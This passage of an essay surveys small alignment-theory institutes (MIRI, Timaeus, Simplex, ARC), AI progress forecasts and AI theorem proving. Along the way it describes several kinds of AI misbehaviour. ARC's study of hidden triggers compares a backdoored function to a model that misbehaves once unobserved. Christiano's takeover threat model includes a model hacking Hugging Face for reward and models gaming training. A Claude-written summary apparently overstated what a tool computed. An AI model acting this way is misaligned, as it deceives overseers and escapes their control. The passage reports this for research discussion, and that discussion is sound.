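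Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round, so the editors rejected it. Schwarz thinks it is absurd to accept ruin rather than pay a blackmailer one dollar. He argues that once you are being blackmailed, it doesn't matter that people who refuse to pay are blackmailed less often. One reader replied that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, someone who would refuse never faces the choice. Schwarz answered that he was assuming a very reliable blackmailer, not a perfect one. He accepts that selfish people who follow functional decision theory may do better on average over their lives, but denies that this is the right test of a decision.

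He also gives a case in which the theory's followers do worse than followers of causal decision theory. Suppose having children would make you miserable, and your father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended having no children, you would probably not exist. You would rather exist, even miserably, so the theory recommends having children. Followers of causal decision theory don't have children and have better lives.

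None of this was why Schwarz advised against publishing the paper as it stood, since he often finds published arguments unconvincing. His report was about gaps that a specialist could see:

- The theory asks what would happen if a mathematical function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. From a mathematical falsehood one can prove anything, so the answer could be that the box contains a million or that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed this as their main open question.
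- They claimed that they could easily adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives causal decision theory from conditions on preferences, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility. Schwarz pointed out that their theory appears to violate two of the theorem's first assumptions.
- They did not mention similar earlier proposals by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher.

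Schwarz says that the journal had other reasons for rejecting the paper than its authors being outsiders. Leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and he thought this paper could probably have been published after more revision. *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a reply from the rationalist forum LessWrong, calls several of his criticisms unfair or wrong. Even so, he had given MIRI a list of specific things to fix, which is more than it got from readers who already agreed with it. The first gap also underlies MIRI's puzzle about the program that must choose between $5 and $10, so fixing it would have helped with more than one problem.

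A different paper on the theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), was accepted by *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's most respected journals. It introduced new counterexamples to both of the leading theories. Benjamin Levinstein was an academic philosopher, but the two papers also differed in content and probably in clarity, so his involvement may not explain why this one was accepted.

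Publication has not led to much use. The philosopher William MacAskill had read a version of the second paper before he wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in 2019. He observed that many rationalists took the theory very seriously while academic decision theorists did not. The later *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* still describes the two sides as stuck, each holding on to its own intuitions. Most philosophers did not think their established theory was broken, so they had little need of a replacement, especially one whose central calculation nobody knew how to do.

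### Importing a theory: Timaeus

An institute can also start from a theory that a discipline has already checked. Timaeus did this with singular learning theory, which the mathematician and statistician Sumio Watanabe developed from the late 1990s. The theory describes how learning in a model with many parameters favors some solutions over others.

Suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and its loss is $w^2$. The loss is below a small number $\varepsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss is $w^4$ instead, the range is from $-\varepsilon^{1/4}$ to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the first range is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. Both models have one parameter and a perfect setting at $w=0$, but the second has ten times as much room for nearly perfect settings. The exponent of $\varepsilon$, 1/2 or 1/4, is the learning coefficient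 $\lambda$. A smaller $\lambda$ means that the loss is flatter around its minimum and the solution is, in effect, simpler.

In ordinary statistical models, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. It can be much lower in neural networks, because many changes to their weights hardly affect what they do. Watanabe used algebraic geometry to show what follows for a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all settings and updates it with each example. After $n$ examples, the learner's weight on a solution with average loss $L$ depends mainly on

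$$nL+\lambda\log n,$$

and the solution with the lowest total dominates.

A learner may therefore choose a simpler but less accurate solution for a while and then switch. Suppose solution A has $\lambda=10$ and solution B has $\lambda=50$, but B's loss is lower by 0.01 per example. B then has an extra complexity penalty of $40\log n$ and a total loss that is lower by $0.01n$. With 10,000 examples the penalty is 368 and the reduction in loss is 100, so the learner chooses A. The two are equal at about 43,000 examples, and beyond that the learner chooses B. If something similar happens in neural network training, a network could change suddenly from one way of solving a task to another, and a change in $\lambda$ might reveal this even when the loss looks smooth.

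Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large network, so Edmund Lau and four co-authors proposed a way to estimate it in 2023. They let the weights move at random near their trained values, with a pull towards low loss, and measured how much the loss rose on average. In the one-parameter examples, if the pull has strength $a$, the average loss is $1/(2a)$ for $w^2$ and $1/(4a)$ for $w^4$. Multiplying by $a$ gives the correct values of $\lambda$, 1/2 and 1/4. They also tested the method on simplified networks of up to 100 million parameters, for which the exact $\lambda$ is known.

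In 2024 Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and five co-authors tracked the estimated learning coefficient of a small language model, with about 3 million parameters, as it trained. They found that training fell into stages, and changes in the coefficient helped to mark the boundaries between them. The model first learned which words tend to follow which, then longer common phrases, and later how to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text.

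This is good evidence that the theory bears on real networks, though developers don't train them in the Bayesian way that Watanabe's theorem assumes. But the experiment identified stages that researchers could also recognise by other means. Finding a dangerous change that ordinary tests had missed would be more useful for alignment.

Timaeus owed its quick start to people trained elsewhere. Daniel Murfet could read Watanabe's proofs because he was already a research mathematician, and the proofs gave the group exact values to test its estimates against. Timaeus is now part of Resolution, but Watanabe's theory doesn't need either organization to survive. Statisticians use another result from it, a formula for comparing models, for reasons unrelated to alignment.

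### Importing a theory: Simplex

Simplex, which the neuroscientist Adam Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers founded in 2024, borrowed from computational mechanics. James Crutchfield and other physicists had been developing this theory since the 1980s to work out how much an observer must remember about a system's past to predict its future.

Suppose a machine emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The first bit doesn't help an observer predict the second, but the second and third will match if the first was 0 and differ if it was 1. An observer who wants to predict the whole future therefore has to remember the first bit. The observer's "belief state" is the set of probabilities they assign to the machine's possible hidden states.

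Language models learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, and might keep only the information they need for that. Shai, Riechers and three co-authors tested this in 2024 by training small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on the output of simple machines. One machine had three hidden states. An observer's belief about which state it is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle. The points an observer can reach form a fractal.

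The network represented each position in a sequence with 64 numbers. The researchers looked for a plane in this 64-dimensional space on which each point would land where the theory predicted, and found the same fractal. With the machine that compares two bits, the network also kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. The researchers couldn't find these distinctions in the last layer alone, which only has to produce that prediction, but they could recover them by combining several layers.

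This was a more demanding test than most in interpretability, because the theory specified the pattern before anyone looked inside the network. The result appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. In 2025, Riechers, Shai and two others explained that some of the distortions in the pattern arise because transformers process earlier symbols in parallel, whereas the theory's ideal observer updates its belief one symbol at a time.

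These experiments used artificial data from machines whose hidden states the researchers knew. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so researchers can't work out what pattern a commercial model should contain. Simplex must get around this problem before developers can learn much from its theory about the systems they sell, but the underlying mathematics doesn't depend on whether Simplex succeeds.

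### Exporting problems: ARC

ARC has tried to turn its own questions into problems that researchers in other disciplines will recognise. In 2025 Christiano, Hilton and two colleagues published a paper on hidden triggers at a conference on theoretical computer science. An attacker changes a function so that it misbehaves on one secret input and agrees with the original almost everywhere else. The defender sees the changed function and an input, and must say whether that input is the trigger. The changed function resembles a model that behaves well until it detects a sign that its developers aren't watching.

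They connected the game to PAC learning. If an efficient algorithm can learn a type of function from examples, then an efficient defender can protect it, though the reverse isn't always true. If programs can be scrambled as thoroughly as most cryptographers believe, no efficient defender can protect programs in general. Learning theorists and cryptographers can work on questions like these without having an opinion on AI risk.

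Michael Winer would like to hand much more of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work to academics. In his essay for ARC, he suggests asking one academic to extend its estimates to transformers, another to study Turing machines, and a third to try a system from condensed matter physics. Each project would test the matching sampling principle on something the academic already understands. He doesn't think the work on real-world data is ready to hand over, because it still requires too much background. The question of what to align a model to is even harder to hand over, since few people know both ARC's methods and the rest of alignment well enough.

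The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) estimation contest was a larger attempt to take its work to outsiders. Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allows any method, including sampling, but says ARC strongly expects that the best possible methods don't sample at all.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in the first phase tended to be variations on sampling, rather than methods like ARC's. The organisers then changed the networks from 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep to 1,024 wide and 16 deep, to make methods like ARC's more competitive. In both phases, contestants could use about as much computation as running the network 65,000 times takes.

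The new networks reduced the ratio of layers to width, $L/n$, from 1/8 to 1/64. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their algorithm's squared error is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, where $K$ is the highest order of cumulant that it tracks. With $K=3$, the change makes this conjectured bound 512 times smaller. ARC had proved an advantage only for wide networks of fixed depth, so the new problem was a fair test of its theory, but success on it would be little evidence about deep, narrow networks. The first phase's result is also useful because it showed ARC where its approach was still losing.

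Opening the problem to outsiders also meant closing loopholes. ARC had warned that contestants could easily cheat the program that counted their computations, for example by altering its stored totals. In the first phase, contestants could do calculations outside this program for a penalty, but the organisers banned this in the second. The second phase closed on 17 October 2026 and offered $100,000 in prizes, on top of $50,000 for the first. At least one team built its entry on cumulants, a small example of outsiders extending ARC's method.

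Another attempt to make ARC's work easier to share ended in December. ARC still has no exact definition of a "mechanistic" estimate, so outsiders cannot always tell whether they have found one. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, describe a possible substitute. The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ samples. If one adds up these errors for every $t$, the total is infinite, because

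$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\dots$$

grows without limit. An estimator whose error fell slightly faster, say as $1/(t\log^2 t)$, would have a finite total. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator with a finite total always exists. If so, researchers might have been able to find mechanistic estimators by searching for finite totals, without having to agree on what the word meant.

ARC found estimators with finite totals for several problems, including random logical formulas. Just as ARC was about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture, in a direct collaboration between the two organisations. ARC checked the counterexample with the proof-checking language Lean and now considers its main conjecture very likely false. The substitute had a second weakness, since methods that spread their samples evenly instead of randomly often have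 finite totals without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues regard this as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle itself, but they call the person-year ARC spent on the conjecture a strategic mistake.

The collaboration worked because ARC had stated the conjecture exactly. OpenAI's model didn't need ARC's intuitions to work on it, and an academic wouldn't have needed them either. But the parts of the programme that most need criticism are often those ARC hasn't managed to state exactly, and for those it still depends on people who have spent months learning how its researchers think.

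Shared venues such as Iliad's conferences could help with that. AIcrowd also lists a NeurIPS workshop on ARC's contest in December 2026. The workshop is likely to reach more people outside alignment, because thousands of machine learning researchers go to NeurIPS anyway.

### Ties or quality?

Good theories are more likely to gain ties to an established discipline, so it is hard to tell whether the ties or the quality of the theory leads to outside use. Functional decision theory allows a partial comparison because its standing changed while the theory stayed much the same. Publication in a leading journal brought it to the right readers, but few of them adopted it. Logical induction, a much more complete theory, was also accepted at an established conference, but few people used it.

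Watanabe's theory was sound and had ties to an established discipline. He had a university post, refereed papers and two textbooks, and his formula for comparing models spread among statisticians. Deep learning researchers mostly ignored the learning coefficient until people with a particular reason to care, including the founders of Timaeus, learned the mathematics and built a way to measure it. The adoption of Kalman's filter had also depended on Stanley Schmidt, who needed a way to navigate a spacecraft. Both theories were sound and in print, and outside use began when someone with a suitable problem came across them.

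Ties to an established discipline make such meetings more likely and improve theories beforehand. In a single report, Schwarz identified the missing step in functional decision theory and two forgotten predecessors. Timaeus could check its estimates against answers that other mathematicians had already worked out. But ties can't create a use for a theory that answers a question nobody else is asking, which may be the main reason so little of MIRI's mathematics has spread.

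An institute doesn't have to join a university to get these benefits. MIRI published in *The Journal of Philosophy* through one co-author, and ARC reached theoretical computer scientists by writing a paper in their terms. FHI had an administrative tie to a university but few intellectual ties to an established discipline.

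## Is there time, and does AI that proves theorems help?

Sumio Watanabe had worked on singular learning theory for more than 20 years before Timaeus applied it to language models, and an alignment institute may not have that long. The dates of the earlier institutes' results give some idea of how long theory takes when things go well.

| Institute | Main result | Years from founding | Use by outsiders | Further years |
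|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Advanced Study (1930) | Computer design, 1946 | 16 | Eight copies by 1953 | 7 |
| Cowles Commission (1932) | Haavelmo's probability approach, 1944 | 12 | Large models of national economies, 1960s | About 20 |
| RIAS (1955) | Kalman filter, 1960 | 5 | NASA studies, 1961; Apollo 11, 1969 | 1 to 9 |
| IHES (1958) | Schemes, from 1960 | 2 | Hundreds of mathematicians by 1970 | 10 |
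| MIRI (theory from 2013) | Logical induction, 2016 | 3 | A few theorists | – |
| ARC (2021) | Theorem on random networks, 2026 | 5 | Very little so far | – |

Outsiders started using a theory from RIAS about 6 years after the institute's founding. The same step took about 12 years for IHES, 23 for the Institute for Advanced Study and 30 for Cowles. These figures are rough, since "use" can mean use by one laboratory or by a whole profession. All four of these older institutes succeeded, so a typical institute would presumably take longer or never produce a theory that outsiders use. An institute that opened today and matched RIAS would have its theory in use by about 2032.

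### How fast is AI moving?

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, expresses progress as a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

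Kalman published his filter five years after RIAS opened, and five years of one person's work is about 10,000 hours. That is 370 times the present horizon, or about 8.5 doublings. If the trend held, models would reach a 10,000-hour horizon in around 31 months, by the middle of 2029.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error that large would shift the 2029 date by only about four months. The doubling time itself could change if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

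This doesn't mean that AI will be able to do Kalman's job in 2029, because nobody can mark a new theory the way METR marks a programming task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests that are harder to check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to verify. Kinniment and colleagues say, however, that models are improving at such work.

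AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

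In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it.

The median forecast for human-level AI in MIRI's 2023 poll was 2032, which would give a new institute about as much time as RIAS needed. If the forecasters assumed steady progress, but progress continues at twice the old rate, the institute would have about three years.

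### Stop first, or prepare now?

MIRI concluded that theory could not arrive in time. When it explained its turn to policy in 2024, it wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It wants governments to suspend frontier AI research by international agreement until people understand these systems far better. Failing that, it wants an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project later.

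This plan depends on a halt that might never come, or might be short. Christiano thinks that delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very hard, and less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. A research field can grow during an indefinite pause, but it has to exist beforehand if the pause is limited or fragile. One reader of MIRI's January 2024 strategy statement made this argument about copying human minds into computers, which some at MIRI favour as a route to smarter researchers. The argument also applies to alignment theory, and MIRI parted with its theorists later that year. MIRI could reasonably reply that other groups still do theory and that it had to choose, but its plan then depends on somebody else funding those groups.

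Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the shortage of time and argues that researchers must work out new ideas now. In *Returning to ARC* he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He expects failures to happen together. Very capable models might learn to game their training however developers set it up, and people might be unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Better tests would then only confirm that the methods had failed.

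Developers could probably gain months or years at that point, not decades. Christiano imagines a chaotic period in which immediate threats take up most of people's attention. AI would speed everything up to some extent, but its conceptual research might still be "slop", produced to look good in the short term. Even if it were better, people might not understand unfamiliar ideas quickly enough to rely on them. A method that researchers had already developed would be much more useful than one they still had to think of.

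He also doubts that researchers would learn much by waiting to see how existing methods fail. A model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to earn a reward is already doing on a small scale what would be dangerous in a more capable model. He cites an essay he wrote in 2016, which he thinks describes the AI of 2026 well, as evidence that people can prepare ten years ahead. MIRI's history is evidence against this, because its researchers spent those years studying idealised agents while companies built neural networks.

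Christiano himself makes the best argument against spending the time on theory. Developers have not pushed existing methods to their limits, and he thinks AI could take over because developers used those methods badly, even if the methods would have worked when used well.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose existing methods break down in 25% of cases and AI takes over in half of those. Suppose also that bad use of workable methods leads to a takeover in 15% of the other cases. Breakdown then adds 12.5 percentage points of takeover risk, and bad use adds 11.25. A theory project with a 10% chance of removing all the risk from breakdown would reduce the total by an average of 1.25 points. Engineers who prevented a fifth of the takeovers from bad use would reduce it by 2.25.

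The comparison could easily be reversed per person, since ARC has five researchers and far more people work on existing methods. The objection strongly supports keeping most of the field on existing methods, as Christiano recommends, but only weakly supports having nobody work on theory. A critic in the same discussion doubted that any alignment technique now in use could scale much further. If the critic is right, Christiano's 20–30% is too low and the case for preparing is stronger.

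Another argument for waiting is that if AI will soon do mathematics faster and more cheaply than people, theorists might achieve more by leaving the work to it.

### Two results from late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier work, which also had to be translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude completed the translation in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed dozens of copies of the model, called agents, working on separate tasks. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of one another's work. The agents did better on a platform that Peng and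 others at Columbia University had designed, which splits each statement into smaller ones and shows which are ready to prove.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a £1 million grant to formalise part of the proof over five years. He compiled Anthropic's code and confirmed that it checks out. In *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, he wrote that mathematically we learn "essentially nothing" from the work, since hardly anyone doubted the theorem and the agents followed the published literature. He was excited instead by the prospect of machines checking new research as it appears.

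Anthropic repeated the exercise in November with 1,000 agents and nobody directing them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they took 28.7 hours and produced a proof one seventh as long. They used about 2 billion output tokens (the fragments of text a model writes), a third as many as before. At the $40 per million listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that output would cost a customer about $80,000. The text the agents read would cost extra, possibly a lot. Anthropic gave the agents a head start by supplying 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, 47 lemmas from the September proof and the definitions they needed.

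OpenAI's result was new mathematics. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. Two spaces match continuously if their points can be paired so that nearby points stay nearby. They match smoothly if the pairing also creates no creases in either direction, so that calculus works the same way on both. The conjecture was that any smooth space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. According to GeekRadar, the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly, and the main result has a proof in Lean. John Milnor had found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, so mathematicians had known for 70 years exactly what such an object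 would be.

### Proofs and definitions

Both problems had exact statements before any AI worked on them. Alignment theory often lacks such statements. Garrabrant's main discovery was the logical induction criterion, and proofs of many desirable properties followed from it. ARC has never managed to define "mechanistic". Functional decision theory still lacks an account of what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output, and a faster prover can't supply one until somebody says what the question means.

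A computer can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses what people care about. For example, designers could prove that a system is indifferent to its off switch, as in MIRI's work on shutdown, and the system still might not repair the switch if it broke.

This problem is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement is one line long. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that some intermediate results use different definitions from the papers they come from, but he found no mathematical error, and the differences don't affect the final theorem. The problem would be larger for a theorem that a model will never deceive its users, because it would depend on definitions of deception and of the situations a user might be in. Somebody would have to judge whether each definition is right.

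A reader of *Returning to ARC* took this argument further. Whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on what they meant, what they had permission to do and whom it affects, and a model's weights record none of this. Formal tools can reason about these things only after somebody has specified them. This is a serious difficulty for the last step of ARC's plan, deciding what counts as bad behaviour, but it matters less for the present step, which is only to predict a network's outputs.

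Trying to prove a theorem can also lead to new definitions. Weil's conjectures were precisely stated, and Grothendieck's attempt to prove them led him to definitions that mathematicians now use far more widely. Some open problems in alignment theory are also stated precisely enough for a machine to work on today. For example, a program can check whether an estimate for ARC's trained network of 432 parameters matches sampling.

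Definitions still seem to have been a larger obstacle than proofs for MIRI. For ARC the two are more evenly matched, since it has clear targets that it can't yet reach. The Cowles Commission's history suggests how much time AI that proves theorems might save in a case like ARC's. Koopmans and his colleagues spent about six years turning Haavelmo's idea into methods that others could use, and AI could have shortened that work a great deal. It would have done little to shorten the previous eleven years, when the Commission lacked a director who could recognise the idea and recruit people to develop it.

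AI has already contributed at least one theorem to alignment theory, the OpenAI model's refutation of a version of ARC's conjecture about cumulative errors. If ARC had been able to use such a model on the question from the start, it might have saved most of the person-year it spent. When refutation takes less work, researchers also risk less time by stating a rough idea as an exact conjecture, because they can find out sooner if it is wrong.

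### Does anyone need to understand the proofs?

In September, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that mass-producing true and false statements could destroy the conditions that new ideas need to develop. They wrote that an AI's ideas would never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians were willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. The signatories included Pierre Deligne, who finished proving the Weil conjectures at IHES.

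Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagreed. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, he pointed out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and called understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He is partly right about theorems on AI safety, because developers could rely on a checked proof that nobody had read, as long as they understood the statement and its definitions.

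The medallists' point applies more strongly to the spread of a theory. Logical induction had sound proofs but few users, and making further theorems about it a thousand times easier to prove would not have given outsiders a reason to learn it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that universities give academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as they have for proofs of open problems. Small institutes' theories have badly needed such explanations, which the institutes could write without large computers.

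In the other reply on Proofs and Prompts, the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan asks why AI should become excellent at proving theorems and stay weak at everything else, and nobody has a good answer. METR's tests support Christiano's low opinion of AI's conceptual work, but only for the models METR could test in 2026. If the weakness disappears within two or three years, the definitions people produce today will be useful only briefly, unless methods developed from those definitions are needed before then.

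### Small groups or large companies?

ARC is trying to automate its own work. Its researchers already use AI extensively, and Christiano is hiring an automation lead to build better tools, get access to models and computing power, and "generally make sure we are automating ourselves as quickly as possible". ARC has gained only two permanent researchers in three years, so automation could help it a lot. The output of the November Fermat run would cost about half the lowest salary that ARC advertised for most researchers in 2023. Agents also don't need three years of training, and Lean can check their proofs without taking up a supervisor's time.

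Other kinds of AI output do take up that time. Another reader of Christiano's post offered ARC a private analysis tool, with a summary written by Claude. According to the summary, the tool calculates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights, which would be close to the breakthrough ARC wants. The figure, 0.953019, matches the sampled accuracy to six decimal places. But an accuracy measured on a million random samples would typically be off by about 0.0002, so an exact calculation would almost never match it that closely. The tool had probably sorted and counted the same samples. Working this out takes a few minutes, but five researchers could spend much of their week on such offers.

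The Fermat proofs suggest that small groups don't have to wait long for capable models. The September model was internal and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. About two months later, Anthropic was selling the public a model whose early version had repeated the work in little more than a day. At the rate of progress METR reports, a model two months behind the best has a time horizon about a third shorter.

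Companies can also run their models at cost, give them far more computing power and learn from results that outsiders never see. Their alignment researchers can use unreleased models every day, while ARC can use them only when invited.

A company that wants to show off its mathematics will probably choose famous problems with exact statements, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did. Replacing a vague term with a good definition brings little publicity, so small groups face less competition in that work. They would be most useful turning vague worries about AI into questions that a prover could settle. They might still depend on a company's goodwill for the hardest of those questions, since the model that refuted ARC's conjecture was not for sale.
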